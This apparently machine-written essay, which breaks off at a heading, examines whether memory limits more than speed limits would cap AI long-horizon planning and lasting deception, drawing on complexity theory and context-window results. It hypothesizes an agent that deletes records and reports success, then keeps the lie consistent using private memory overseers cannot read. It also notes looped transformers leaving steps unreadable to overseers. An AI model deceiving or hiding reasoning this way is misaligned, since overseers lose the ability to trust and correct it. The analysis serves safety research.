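# What memory limits and speed limits imply for AI planning and deception

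## Time, memory and the claim under test

Every computation uses time and memory, and since the 1960s computer scientists have studied how far one can substitute for the other. The question has practical importance for large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models read and write text in tokens, units about the size of a short word. A model can generate only so many tokens per second and take only so much text into account at once. AI safety researchers worry about systems that could pursue long plans without supervision, or deceive their overseers for weeks. Both abilities seem to require a good memory. If they depend on memory more than speed, capping an AI system's memory would restrict them, while capping its speed might only slow them down.

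### Time, space and serial depth

Long multiplication shows the difference between time and memory. Suppose someone has to multiply 4,738 by 2,956, with both numbers printed on a card. The school method takes sixteen single-digit multiplications and some addition. It produces four rows (28,428, 23,690, 42,642 and 9,476), which the person writes down, shifts into position and adds up to get 14,005,528.

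*Time*, as computer scientists use the word, is the number of steps a task takes. *Speed* is steps per second. Someone who calculates twice as fast finishes in half the minutes but takes the same steps and uses the same amount of paper. *Space* is the amount of rewritable working memory a computation uses at once. By convention, this excludes the final answer, and also the card, because nobody writes on it. The space used here is the four rows, which total 19 digits.

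Without paper, most people forget one of the rows. But a less familiar method needs hardly any memory. The person works out the answer one column at a time from the right, calling out each digit along the way. The units column gives 8 × 6 = 48, so the person calls out 8 and carries 4. The tens column gives 3 × 6 plus 8 × 5, plus the carried 4, which makes 62, so the person calls out 2 and carries 6. The running sum never passes 135. With a finger on the card to keep the place, the person has to remember only three digits at a time instead of nineteen, because each new sum replaces the last. The method still takes sixteen small multiplications. Saving memory usually adds more time than this, and theorists have proved general results about how much.

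*Serial depth* is the length of the longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Sixteen friends could do the sixteen small multiplications at the same time, but the carrying in this method has to be done in order, because the hundreds column needs the 6 carried from the tens, and the thousands column needs the 13 carried from the hundreds. Beyond a certain point, adding more helpers therefore doesn't make the calculation faster.

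Losing the card also has a different effect from losing a row. A person who loses the row 42,642 can calculate it again from the card with four more multiplications, because the row is stored work. The card is stored information, so a person who loses it can't recover it by calculating, however fast they are. An AI system holds both kinds, and a memory limit affects each differently.

### Where a language model keeps information

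A language model generates one token at a time. It passes the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which transforms the output of the layer below, and the top layer yields the next token. The model adds that token to the text and starts again. It draws on information in five places as it does this.

| Place | What it holds | Who can read it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The billions of numbers that training sets | The developer can copy them, but researchers can interpret only parts | Until the developer retrains or retires the model |
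| Context window | The text the model can take into account for its next token: instructions, messages, files, tool results | The company running the model; users see much of it | Until the task ends, the window fills up or a summary replaces the text |
| Key-value cache | Internal results for each earlier token, stored to avoid recomputing them | Nobody directly: the company can copy the numbers, but they are not text | As long as the request runs, or somewhat longer if the company saves it |
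| Chain of thought | Intermediate text that the model writes before its answer and reads back | The developer; users often get only a summary | Until the answer, or for the whole conversation in some systems |
| External memory | Files, notes or databases outside the window | Anyone with access to the store | Until a person or the agent deletes it |

The weights hold by far the most knowledge, but an ordinary model does not change them while it works. They are like the multiplication tables a person learned at school, which are indispensable for a calculation but can't store a carried digit. The chain of thought does serve as working memory, and it takes up room in the context window like any other text. Some developers discard it after each answer. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash keeps it from one turn to the next, a feature that *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*, an article from the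 education company DeepLearning.AI, calls thought preservation.

The key-value cache stores the results of earlier computation, and a company can delete it and rebuild it from the text. According to the price list in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* documentation, processing a million tokens of fresh input costs $10. Processing them and keeping the cache costs $12.50 for five minutes or $20 for an hour, and each later reading of the cache costs $0.25, a fortieth of the price of recomputing it. That is a good reason to keep the cache, but a customer who lets it lapse loses only money and a few seconds.

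Once text has dropped out of the context window, the model cannot recompute it and can recover it only from a saved copy. Its overseers may have a copy that the model cannot access. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* product page, the company by default retains data from its Fable models for 30 days for safety monitoring. The people checking a model's statements may therefore be able to read them after the model no longer can.

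External memory looks like the obvious cure for a full window, and an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) usually has some. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, a survey of such systems, describe the arrangement formally. The agent has a memory state *M*, which can take any form and can carry over from earlier tasks. Its next action, however, does not depend on *M* directly:

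m = R(M, o, Q) and a = π(o, m, Q)

Here *o* is the agent's current observation and *Q* is the task. *R* is a retrieval step that picks out a relevant portion *m* of the memory store, and the model, π, chooses the action *a* from *o*, *m* and *Q*. The store can be very large, but the model uses only the portion that *R* retrieves.

Information can go missing at three points in this loop. When the agent writes to the store, it saves only what seems likely to be useful later. When the system tidies the store, it merges entries and discards some. When the agent needs a note, retrieval may fail to find it if nothing in the current situation hints that it exists. *Compaction*, which replaces earlier context with a shorter summary so that work can continue, can also leave out what later turns out to matter.

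### How large the cache is, and why it slows the model down

The cache has a size that anyone can calculate for a model with a published design. In each layer, the model stores two lists of numbers for every earlier token: a *key*, which it uses to judge how relevant that token is to the current one, and a *value*, which holds what the token contributes if it is relevant. A layer keeps several such pairs side by side, one for each *key-value head*, and the *head size* is the length of each list. For a standard design, then:

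bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number

The 2 stands for the key and the value. The formula applies directly to Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B, an open-weight model (anyone can download its weights). It has 94 layers, 4 key-value heads per layer, a head size of 128 and numbers of 2 bytes each. One token therefore takes 2 × 94 × 4 × 128 × 2 = 192,512 bytes, or about 193 kilobytes. As plain text, the same token takes perhaps four or five bytes. The July 2025 version has a window of 262,144 tokens, so a single conversation that fills it needs a cache of 50.5 gigabytes.

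To produce each new token, the model has to compare it with every earlier one, which means reading the whole cache. This slows the model down because the chips can do the arithmetic faster than their memory can deliver the numbers. Engineers call such a step memory-bound. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, Roitman (2026) describes attention, the part of the model that uses the cache, as memory-bound, and the feed-forward layers, which make up most of the rest, as compute-bound.

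As a rough example, Nvidia's DGX B200 server has eight chips with a total of 1,440 gigabytes of fast memory, which they can read at up to 64 terabytes per second. The Qwen weights take up 470 gigabytes at 2 bytes per number, leaving room for nineteen conversations with full windows. To generate the next token for all nineteen, the server has to read about 959 gigabytes of cache, which takes 15 milliseconds. That limits each conversation to about 67 tokens per second, even without counting the time to read the weights. If the same nineteen conversations were only 4,096 tokens long, reading their caches would take about a quarter of a millisecond. Serving many users together doesn't reduce the cache reading, because the server can read the weights once for the whole batch but has to read each conversation's cache separately.

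A long memory therefore reduces speed, and the company running the model can serve fewer customers. The size of the effect depends on the design. Storing each number in one byte instead of two cuts the cache in half. DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model from another Chinese developer, replaces the separate keys and values with a compressed list of 576 numbers per layer. Over 61 layers at 2 bytes per number, that makes about 70 kilobytes per token, a little more than a third of the Qwen figure. So the number of tokens a model can remember depends on its design as well as on how many gigabytes the machine has.

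### Context lengths and speeds in late 2026

By late 2026 the leading models had context windows of about a million tokens, or roughly 1,500 printed pages. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, in its *LLM Performance Leaderboard*, defines the window as the maximum number of input and output tokens combined, and measures output speed from the moment the first text arrives. The last column below shows how long a model would need to fill its window if it wrote without pause, calculated by dividing the window by the speed.

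| Model | Context window (tokens) | Output speed (tokens per second) | Hours to fill the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic, November 2026) | 1,000,000 | 103 | 2.7 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Anthropic, September 2026) | 1,000,000 | 62–67 | 4.1–4.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, September 2026) | 1,050,000 | 45–54 | 5.4–6.5 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash (Google, 2026) | 1,000,000 | 204 | 1.4 |

The speeds of the Anthropic and OpenAI models come from Artificial Analysis' own tests, reported on pages such as *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* and *GPT-6 Astra*. They are given as ranges because they vary with server load and test date. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on November 17, has the same context window as its predecessor, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

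No model fills its window in a single step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* documentation lists limits of 922,000 tokens for input and 128,000 for a single output. An agent's window also fills faster than the table suggests, because the files it opens and the results its tools return take up space. Fitting a million tokens in the window doesn't guarantee that a model will use them well, though GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test of finding hidden passages in texts of 512,000 to a million tokens, as the software developer Simon Willison reported.

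Speed has recently increased more than window length. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 kept the million-token window of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8 (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and versions 5.1 and 5.2 have kept it since. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic said its 5.2 models generate tokens up to 30% faster than the 5.1 models, though the test figures in the table suggest a larger gain. Anthropic also offers a fast mode that runs up to 2.5 times as quickly for twice the price per token.

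In the tests by Artificial Analysis, however, the model with the best overall score was among the slowest to finish. Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting ranked first of 74 models but took 44.1 minutes per task, against a median of 12.9 for comparable models. Nearly four minutes passed before the first word of an answer, which at 103 tokens per second is long enough to write more than 20,000 tokens of reasoning. The model does well by taking many steps, and the text it produces along the way has to fit in its memory.

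### The argument

*Long-horizon planning* means choosing and carrying out a long series of actions towards a goal, where the benefits of early actions come only much later. A horizon is long because it contains many actions that depend on one another, and a fast agent might complete a thousand of them in an hour. An agent moving a company's records to a new database, for instance, needs information on the last day about which tables it altered on the first, which repairs it put off and why it rejected the simpler approach.

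*Lasting deception* means keeping another party in a false belief over many exchanges, without contradiction. A single lie can take just one sentence. But if the same agent deletes some of the records by mistake and reports that all of them arrived, it then has to answer questions about the missing records, write progress reports and explain odd totals in ways that fit the first report.

The hypothesis about these two abilities has three premises and a conclusion:

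1. Long-horizon planning and lasting deception both need memory more than they need speed.
2. Present AI systems are shorter of memory than of speed.
3. Neither extra computing time nor outside notes can cheaply replace the missing memory.

Therefore, limits on memory cap both abilities, in a way that limits on speed would not.

The claim about what planning and deception need is about the tasks themselves, whoever performs them. Chess players who send their moves by post can take days over each one and still play deep, patient games. A player who could not see the board or recall the position would struggle badly. Speed matters more when there is a deadline, as when an intruder in a computer network has to finish before the defenders notice. The claim is that such deadlines are the exception in long plans and long deceptions.

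The claim that present systems are shorter of memory than of speed compares two quantities with different units, so it needs a test. A reasonable one is to double the memory in one trial and the speed in another, and see which change lets the system finish more of the long tasks it now fails. The table gives a first idea of the pressure on memory. Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as working on problems for days, and three days of unbroken writing at 103 tokens per second comes to almost 27 million tokens, or about 27 full windows. Real agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, but even a tenth of that output would overflow the window, so something has to carry information from one window to the next. Anthropic also reports that the model can coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of it or other models that take on parts of the job. Together they can hold far more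 text than one window, though none holds all of it.

Most of the dispute is about whether time and notes can replace memory, and the answer depends largely on what "cheaply" means. If a system can recompute what it has lost, a fast enough machine can make up for a memory limit by taking more steps. This works for stored work, such as the cache, but stored information, such as what the agent told a colleague on Tuesday, has to be kept in notes. Notes take almost no resources to keep. Their main drawbacks are that the agent may fail to write something down or look it up, and perhaps that others may read them.

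That last drawback matters more for deception than for planning. An agent moving a database can keep its plan in an open file, and its employer will probably welcome this. An agent hiding a mistake cannot safely record it where its overseers will look. It needs *private memory*, meaning information that a system carries forward and that its overseers, whether people or programs, cannot read. "Limits on memory" can therefore mean a cap on everything a system stores or only on its private memory, and the three premises could hold for one kind of cap and fail for the other.

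## How far memory can be traded for time

Whether extra computing time can make up for missing memory is partly a mathematical question, and the answer depends on whether the computation can reread its input. If it can, time can replace far more memory than most experts believed before 2025, though the extra time needed is enormous. When the input arrives once and then disappears, no amount of time can make up for missing memory on some tasks.

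### Steps, cells and the classes P and PSPACE

Theorists measure memory in cells, each holding one symbol. A machine changes only a few cells at each step, so in *t* steps it can touch at most about *t* of them. But it can reuse cells, so a machine with few cells can run for a very long time. If each of *s* cells holds a 0 or a 1, the memory has 2^s possible contents. A machine that returns to the same contents, at the same point in its program and its input, will repeat itself forever, so any run that ends must end within about 2^s steps. Forty cells are enough to count to a trillion.

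The board game Hex illustrates this reuse. Two players take turns filling the 121 cells of a board. A program can work out which player can force a win from a given position by trying every continuation in turn. There may be as many as 10^200 continuations, but the program stores only the one it is currently trying, which is at most 121 moves, or less than a thousand bits. When it finishes with one continuation, it writes the next one over it.

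*P* is the class of problems solvable in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³. *PSPACE* is the class of problems solvable with memory that grows no faster than such a power, however long the computation takes. PSPACE includes Hex on boards of any size and many planning problems. It also includes everything in P, because a short computation can't use much memory. Most specialists believe PSPACE is larger than P. If the two were equal, every problem solvable with modest memory could also be solved reasonably fast, and the contrast between memory limits and speed limits would lose much of its theoretical basis.

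As of early December 2026, no one had proved whether P equals PSPACE. NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, lies between P and PSPACE, so a proof that P equals PSPACE would also prove that P equals NP. Whether P equals NP was still an open question on December 3, when Lance Fortnow discussed it in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). A proof that P differs from NP would also show that P differs from PSPACE, but Fortnow does not expect to see one in his lifetime. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, a November 25 blog post about that month's AI-generated proofs, Aaronson (2026) wrote instead that a proof is "not far". One of those AI-generated proofs settled VP versus VNP, an algebraic analogue of P versus NP. But according to Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it is still unknown whether a computer can count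 the solutions of NP problems in polynomial time.

### A small memory and a very long search

In 1970 Walter Savitch found a way to save memory that shows how much can be saved and how much extra time it takes. Suppose we want to know whether a route leads from A to B in a network of a million places. The ordinary method explores outwards from A and marks each place it reaches, which takes a million bits of memory and one look at each link.

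Savitch's method checks whether a route from A to B exists without marking the places it has visited. Any route has a midpoint, so the program tries every place as the midpoint M, checking whether A connects to M in half the number of steps and M to B in the other half. It checks each half in the same way, with a midpoint of its own. After twenty halvings, it only has to check whether two places are directly linked. The program holds at most twenty nested questions at a time, each with three 20-bit place names, or about 1,200 bits in all. But each question can generate two million smaller ones, so the total number of questions can reach about 10^126.

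*Catalytic space-efficient algorithms for Distance and Determinant* (2026) describes this trade as squeezing the problem into very little space at the expense of running time. The best known deterministic polynomial-time method, by Barnes and colleagues, saves much less memory. For a million places, it reduces memory use roughly twentyfold, ignoring constants, and researchers have had great difficulty improving on it.

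Savitch's argument also applies to machines that can make lucky guesses. An ordinary machine can do whatever a guessing machine does with *s* cells by using about *s*² cells, so guessing can at best reduce the memory needed to about its square root.

### From t/log t to the square root of t

A more general question is how much memory an arbitrary computation of *t* steps needs. The usual model is the multitape Turing machine, an idealised computer with a fixed number of long tapes. Each tape has a head that reads and writes one cell at a time and moves at most one cell per step.

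In the 1970s John Hopcroft, Wolfgang Paul and Leslie Valiant proved that about t/log t memory cells are always enough to simulate a run of t steps (logarithms are to base 2). They treated the run as a network of intermediate results, each calculated from a few earlier ones. The simulation saves memory by discarding some results and recalculating them when they are next needed. Even this modest saving can be slow to achieve. A related method for evaluating logic circuits takes exponential time, according to *Simulating time with square-root space* (2025), a set of notes on a talk by the complexity theorist Ryan Williams.

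For about fifty years, nobody improved on this bound for machines with several tapes. Then *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) proved that about √(t log t) cells are enough. Theorists had long assumed that nothing like this was possible, and some had built other results on that assumption. Williams (2025) noted in slides for a later talk that pebbling could not have produced the new bound, because some networks require t/log t pebbles.

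The proof cuts the run into blocks of *b* steps and each tape into stretches of *b* cells, arranged so that each head stays within one stretch during a block. To replay a block, the simulation needs the machine's state at the end of the previous block and the contents that earlier blocks left in the few stretches of tape the block uses. It can recover these by replaying the earlier blocks in the same way, back to the input.

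This gives a tree of up to t/b levels, with the final block at the root and the blocks it depends on as its children. Goldreich, in *Simulating Time in Square-Root Space*, identifies this step as the core of the result. An early block appears in many places in the tree because many later blocks depend on it, and the simulation recomputes it each time.

On its own, this saves no memory. The obvious method works down one branch at a time and stores about *b* cells of partial results at each of t/b levels, for a total of about *t* cells. When Stephen Cook and colleagues introduced the tree evaluation problem in 2012, they conjectured that this storage was unavoidable. James Cook and Ian Mertz refuted the conjecture in 2024 with a method that writes new values on top of memory already in use.

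A small example shows how this is possible. Suppose a program has to multiply *x* by *y*, and each takes a long subroutine to calculate. The only free space is one cell for the answer. Two other cells, A and B, hold 7 and 5, which another part of the program will need later. The subroutines can add *x* to A or subtract it again, and do the same with *y* and B. Let *x* be 3 and *y* be 4. The program multiplies A by B four times, adding or subtracting each product in the answer cell:

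| Last action | A | B | Change to the answer | Answer so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 5 | +35 | 35 |
| Add *x* to A | 10 | 5 | −50 | −15 |
| Add *y* to B | 10 | 9 | +90 | 75 |
| Subtract *x* from A | 7 | 9 | −63 | 12 |

The answer is 12, which is 3 × 4. The program then subtracts *y* from B, and both borrowed cells hold their old contents again. The program didn't need separate cells for *x* and *y*, but it had to run each subroutine twice. If those subroutines use the same trick on their own inputs, the number of runs multiplies with each level.

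Cook and Mertz made this work for any function of whole blocks by rewriting the function as a polynomial. With their method, the simulation uses about

b + (t/b) × log b

cells. Larger blocks increase the first term and smaller blocks increase the second. The two are about equal when *b* is √(t log t), which gives the theorem. There is one complication, because the simulation can't know in advance which earlier blocks a given block depends on. Williams's method tries every possible pattern of head movements, and the replay reveals when a pattern is wrong.

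For a run of 10^12 steps, log t is about 40, so √(t log t) is about 6.3 million cells, ignoring constant factors. The 1970s bound gives 25 billion.

But the simulation takes vastly longer than the original run, which an ordinary processor performing a billion steps per second finishes in 17 minutes. With blocks of 6.3 million steps, the tree has about 158,000 levels. Even with only two children per block, it would have about 2^158,000 nodes, a number with more than 47,000 digits. No theorem rules out a simulation that is both small and fast, but nobody knows of one. So time can in principle replace a surprising amount of memory, but this doesn't refute the premise that it can't do so without a huge increase in running time.

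The theorem also depends on the type of machine. A real computer can jump to any memory address in one step, while a tape head has to travel there. *Separating RAM and Multitape Turing Machines with Short Random Oracles* (Chen and Wang, 2026) gives strong evidence that some tasks taking *n* steps on a machine with direct access take nearly n² steps on tapes. Applying Williams's theorem to n² steps gives about *n* cells, so it no longer saves memory.

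The theorem covers logic circuits and programs that access memory in an order fixed in advance. *Improved Bounds on the Space Complexity of Circuit Evaluation* (Shalunov, 2025) soon lowered the memory requirement for circuits further. *Some Recent Developments in Space Complexity* (Williams, 2026) announced extensions beyond multitape machines, from joint work by Williams and Danil Sibgatullin.

### Some problems need nearly s² steps

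A method for saving memory can also be used to prove that some problems take a long time. The proof uses the space hierarchy theorem, an older result that a machine with substantially more memory can solve problems that a machine with less cannot.

Some problems solvable with *s* cells of memory need nearly s² steps, which is close to a trillion steps for a million cells. If every such problem could be solved in s^1.8 steps, then by Williams's theorem each could also be solved with about s^0.9 cells, apart from a logarithmic factor. That would contradict the hierarchy theorem, because s^0.9 is far smaller than *s*. The same argument works for any exponent below 2.

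One such problem is to decide whether a given program will halt without exceeding a given memory budget. *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness* (2025) applies the same simulation to the more natural problem of deciding whether any string passes every machine in a given set of simple pattern-checking machines.

A bound of *s*² is still far from a proof that P and PSPACE differ, which would require a problem that takes more time than any fixed power of *s*. Aaronson (2025) observed in *Ryan Williams strikes again* that the separation would follow if the theorem could be applied recursively to increase the exponent. But the simulation turns a fast program into one that uses little memory and runs extremely slowly, and a second application would have to start from a fast program.

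### Results from 2026

Williams's bound was still the record for deterministic multitape machines in August 2026, according to an unsigned online list of open problems. Logan Nye had claimed an improvement to √t but withdrew it in January because of an error. According to another entry in the list, *Put Tree Evaluation in O(log n) space*, evaluating trees with slightly less memory would be enough to reach √t. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (Henzinger, Pyne and Ragavan, 2026) gives a version of the √t result that uses about √t cells of free memory plus borrowed memory, which it has to return with its contents intact.

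*You Need Much Less Memory than Time*, in Communications of the ACM, listed randomised machines, which flip coins as they run, among the cases still open after Williams's proof. The block method relies on replaying parts of the run, and a replay matches the original only if every coin flip has the same result. Recording all the flips could take *t* cells, which would eliminate the memory saving.

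In November 2026, Ben Daniel (2026), in *Randomized, Quantum and Postselected Multitape Time in Deterministic Space t/sqrt(log t)*, found a way around the problem. The simulation counts how many of the possible coin sequences would lead the machine to accept, so it doesn't have to keep a record of any particular one. The method comes from AI-generated proofs that refuted the exponential time hypothesis, an influential conjecture about how long certain logic puzzles must take, which Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) had reported in October. It also works for quantum computers, but saves much less than Williams's method does for deterministic machines:

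| Method | Machines covered | Cells needed | For 10^12 steps, ignoring constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct simulation | All | t | 1,000 billion |
| Counting coin sequences (2026) | Randomised and quantum multitape machines | t/√(log t) | 158 billion |
| Pebbling (1970s) | Nearly all common deterministic machines | t/log t | 25 billion |
| Replaying blocks (2025) | Deterministic multitape machines | √(t log t) | 6.3 million |

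This does not prove that coin flips inherently require more memory. In October, Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reported an OpenAI proof that computations with very small (logarithmic) memory can do without coin flips altogether. But these results concern the probability that a machine gives a certain answer. A simulation that had to reproduce one particular run would need the results of that run's coin flips, which it can't work out afterwards.

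### Tasks where losing memory is expensive

The general theorems leave a wide gap between what is possible and what is practical. For some specific tasks, researchers know much better how much memory trades for how much time.

Sorting has one of the mildest tradeoffs between memory and time. Suppose a program can reread a list of a million numbers but can hold only 1,000 of them at a time. It reads through the list, keeps the 1,000 smallest numbers and outputs them in order. Then it reads the list again for the next 1,000. Sorting the whole list this way takes 1,000 passes, or a billion readings. With room for 100,000 numbers it takes only ten passes, so a hundred times less memory requires a hundred times more reading.

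Allan Borodin and Stephen Cook proved in the early 1980s that no method can do much better. For a list of *n* numbers, time multiplied by space must be at least about *n*²/log *n*. Roughly speaking, a program's memory limits how many correctly ranked numbers it can output during a stretch too short to read most of the list, so it needs many such stretches.

The trade-off between memory and time is steeper in code-breaking. Suppose an attacker knows a cipher's output for a standard message and wants to find which of *N* possible keys produced it. Trying every key takes *N* steps and almost no memory. Alternatively, the attacker can compute and store the output for every key in advance, then find the right key with one lookup.

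Martin Hellman described a compromise in 1980. The attacker encrypts the standard message with a random key, converts the output into another key by a fixed rule, and repeats this to make a chain of *c* keys. The attacker stores only the first and last keys of each chain in the table. To break a cipher later, the attacker converts the intercepted output into a key and continues the chain until it reaches a stored last key. Recomputing that chain from its first key then usually reveals the missing key.

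If two chains meet, they coincide from then on and waste space. This becomes a serious problem once a table of *m* chains is so large that m × c² exceeds *N*. Hellman's solution was to use *c* separate tables, each with its own conversion rule. The attacker stores M = m × c chains in total, and a search takes about T = c² steps. When m × c² equals *N*, these combine into the trade-off curve

M² × T = N²

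For a trillion keys, after a preparation of about a trillion steps, the curve gives these figures:

| Stored chains (M) | Steps per search (T) |
|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 trillion |
| 10 million | 10 billion |
| 100 million | 100 million |
| 1 billion | 1 million |
| 10 billion | 10,000 |

Each tenfold cut in memory makes the search a hundred times longer. With only a million chains, the table is useless because trying every key takes no longer. But Hellman's curve describes one method, and a better one may exist. The known lower bound for attacks that treat the cipher as a black box requires only that *M* × *T* be at least about *N*. The table holds the results of earlier computation, so an attacker who loses it can rebuild it by repeating the trillion steps.

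Learning a hidden parity is different, because the learner can't gradually trade memory for time. The secret is a string of *n* bits. Each example gives a random selection of positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of 1s there. Suppose one example shows that positions 1 and 2 contain an odd number of 1s, and another shows that positions 1, 2 and 3 contain an even number. Position 3 must then hold a 1. A learner can work out the entire secret by combining slightly more than *n* examples in this way. But to combine two examples, it has to store both, and each takes *n* bits.

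For a secret of *n* = 100,000 bits, storing enough examples to work it out takes about 10 billion bits, or 1.25 gigabytes. A learner could instead store a single guess and replace it whenever an example contradicts it. This takes little memory, but there are 2^100,000 possible guesses. Ran Raz proved in 2016 that a learner with less than n²/25 bits of memory, here 50 megabytes, needs a number of examples that grows exponentially with *n*. This holds however much the learner calculates between examples, so a faster processor doesn't reduce the number needed. Raz also used the theorem to design an encryption scheme that is secure against any attacker whose memory is below the limit, however fast the attacker's computer.

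Raz's theorem is the clearest mathematical case of a memory limit preventing something that a speed limit cannot. The theorem applies only if the learner sees each example once. If the learner could reread the examples from a file, a method that Douglas Wiedemann published in 1986 would recover the secret with a few megabytes of working memory in roughly 300,000 passes, which is slow but feasible.

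### Worst cases, large inputs and events that happen only once

Most of these results are about worst cases. If P and PSPACE differ, every fast program must fail on some instances of certain problems, but those may not be instances anyone wants to solve. Fortnow similarly notes that even if P and NP differ, existing programs may handle the practical cases well. Raz's theorem is stronger in this respect, because it applies to secrets and examples chosen at random. But unlike most conversations and projects, its artificial task contains no regularities that would let a learner summarise what it has seen.

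The results are also asymptotic, meaning they describe how requirements grow with input size. An AI system's memory has a definite size, such as a context window of a million tokens, and we can't tell from a theorem that ignores constant factors whether a particular task will fit into it. The estimate of 6.3 million cells for a trillion steps could easily be off by a factor of ten or more.

The most important limitation for AI agents is the assumption that the input can be reread. That is reasonable for a document or a codebase, but many events an agent must deal with happen only once, such as when a colleague mentions a deadline in a call or a server reports an error without logging it.

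For events of this kind, a counting argument gives a firm limit. Suppose *n* yes-or-no events occur, and somebody may later ask about any one of them. There are 2^n possible histories, but a memory of fewer than *n* bits has fewer than 2^n possible states, so at least two histories must leave it in the same state. If the question is about an event on which those two histories differ, the system will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one. Extra computing time does not help, because the memory does not hold the information needed to tell the two histories apart.

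An agent can do better if it knows which questions are likely, since it can then record only what they require. An agent that can reread a complete log may also manage with a small working memory, though this takes many passes through the log.

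## What a limited context window allows a language model to compute

A context window works as rewritable memory. Once it is full, each new token displaces the oldest one. A model that keeps writing can therefore keep reusing the same window, much as the Hex program reuses its few hundred bits. Computer scientists now know exactly how much a model could compute this way, but the result needs care when applied to real models because their windows have a fixed size.

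### A window of *s* tokens is worth about *s* cells

The main theorem comes from Li and Wang (2025), in *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete*. It concerns transformers, the design behind nearly all current language models, and assumes that the transformer has a fixed size. In other words, the number of parameters and the precision of each one stay the same however long the input is. WINDOW[s(n)] is the class of yes-or-no problems that such a transformer can solve on inputs of length *n* with a window of about s(n) tokens. SPACE[s(n)] is the class that a Turing machine can solve with about s(n) cells. Provided the window is long enough to hold the input,

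WINDOW[s(n)] = SPACE[s(n)]

If a transformer can write any number of tokens before it answers, and its context window grows as a fixed power of the input's length, it can solve exactly the problems in PSPACE.

Half of the proof shows that a transformer can't do more with a window of *s* tokens than a computer can with a similar amount of memory. The computer can imitate the transformer by keeping the last *s* tokens in a buffer. It works out each new token using about *s* more cells of scratch memory, then clears that memory, adds the token to the buffer and deletes the oldest one.

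The other half requires showing that the transformer can imitate any Turing machine that uses *s* cells. Li and Wang use the Post machine, a device from the 1930s whose only memory is a queue, as an intermediate step. It removes a symbol from the front and adds one at the back, which is also how a full context window behaves.

Suppose the tape holds A B C D E and the machine's head is on C. The window holds the same symbols in a cycle that starts at the head, so from oldest to newest it reads C D E A B. If the machine's rule is to replace C with X and move right, the model writes X and C drops out. The window now reads D E A B X, with D at the front because the head is now on D. If the rule is to move left instead, the model writes X and then copies D, E and A in turn, so the window reads B X D E A, with B at the front.

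A transformer with a single layer and a single attention head can simulate a Turing machine whose tape fits in its context window. Each token records a tape symbol and the machine's current state. Attention fetches the symbol from the oldest token in the window and the state from the newest, and the feed-forward part works as a lookup table that gives the next token. A longer tape requires changing only the numbers that encode how far back each token is. If the lookup table is that of a universal machine, which runs whatever program its input contains, one fixed transformer could run any program that fits in the window along with its data.

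### The cost in tokens

Moving the head left takes almost a full pass through the queue, so simulating *t* steps on *s* cells can take about t × s tokens. A million steps on a million cells would take a trillion tokens. Claude Fable 5.2, at 103 tokens per second, would need about 300 years to write them.

*Efficient Turing Machine Simulation with Transformers* (Li and Wang, 2025) reduces the number of tokens needed per step by using many queues of different lengths. Symbols close to the tape head sit in a short queue that the model can cycle through quickly. Symbols further away sit in longer queues, which the model needs less often. With six levels, a tape of a million cells uses queues of roughly ten, a hundred, a thousand symbols and so on, and a step takes some multiple of ten tokens on average instead of about a million. Each token carries one symbol for every queue, and separate attention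 heads read the fronts of the queues. Large models have thousands of attention heads across their layers, enough in theory for each queue to be only twice as long as the one before.

In October 2026, Zhou and Lu's *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* reduced the number of tokens further. A looped transformer passes its internal results through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. With *L* loops, it can carry out *L* steps of the queue simulation per token, which reduces both the number of tokens and the window length by a factor of *L*. In their worked example, a queue of seven symbols fits into a window of three tokens with three loops. The model writes down the machine's state at steps 6, 9 and 12, but writes no text that an overseer could read for the steps in between.

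This reduces only the amount of visible text. The key-value cache still holds about *s* entries, because each loop keeps its own cache, and the model still performs just as many steps in sequence. With a thousand loops, a tape of a million cells needs a window of about a thousand tokens, but the cache holds about a million entries, so a short window doesn't have to mean a small memory. Zhou and Lu also assume that the input is already in the cache in the right arrangement, and don't count the work of putting it there.

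### Why earlier proofs needed much longer windows

Theorists had already proved that transformers could run any program if they wrote out their reasoning. But most of these proofs required a context window long enough to hold the input and the entire computation. For the Hex program, that could mean a window of about 10^200 tokens.

In ordinary chain of thought, a language model adds text but never erases any. If its context window also grows only as a fixed power of the input's length, the model fills the window after a polynomial number of steps and can solve only problems in P.

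*PENCIL* (Yang, Srebro and colleagues, 2025) had removed this restriction a few months before the window theorem by letting the model erase its intermediate work. The model writes one marker when it starts a subtask, a second before the answer and a third after it. Software then deletes the intermediate work and keeps the answer. A computation of *t* steps in *s* cells takes about *t* tokens and a window of about *s*, which is more efficient than the queue, although the model's numerical precision must increase slightly with input length.

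One of the tests used quantified Boolean formulas. Two players take turns in a fixed order setting a formula's variables to true or false, one trying to make the formula true and the other false, and the model must determine who can force a win. This is among the hardest problems in PSPACE. With ten variables, the full working ran to as many as 151,661 tokens, but erasing finished parts kept the context to at most 649. A small transformer trained to erase got every ten-variable test right, against 73% for one trained on ordinary chain of thought. On a related problem with a single player, the first scored 100% and the second 50%, which is no better than guessing.

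### What happens when the window cannot grow

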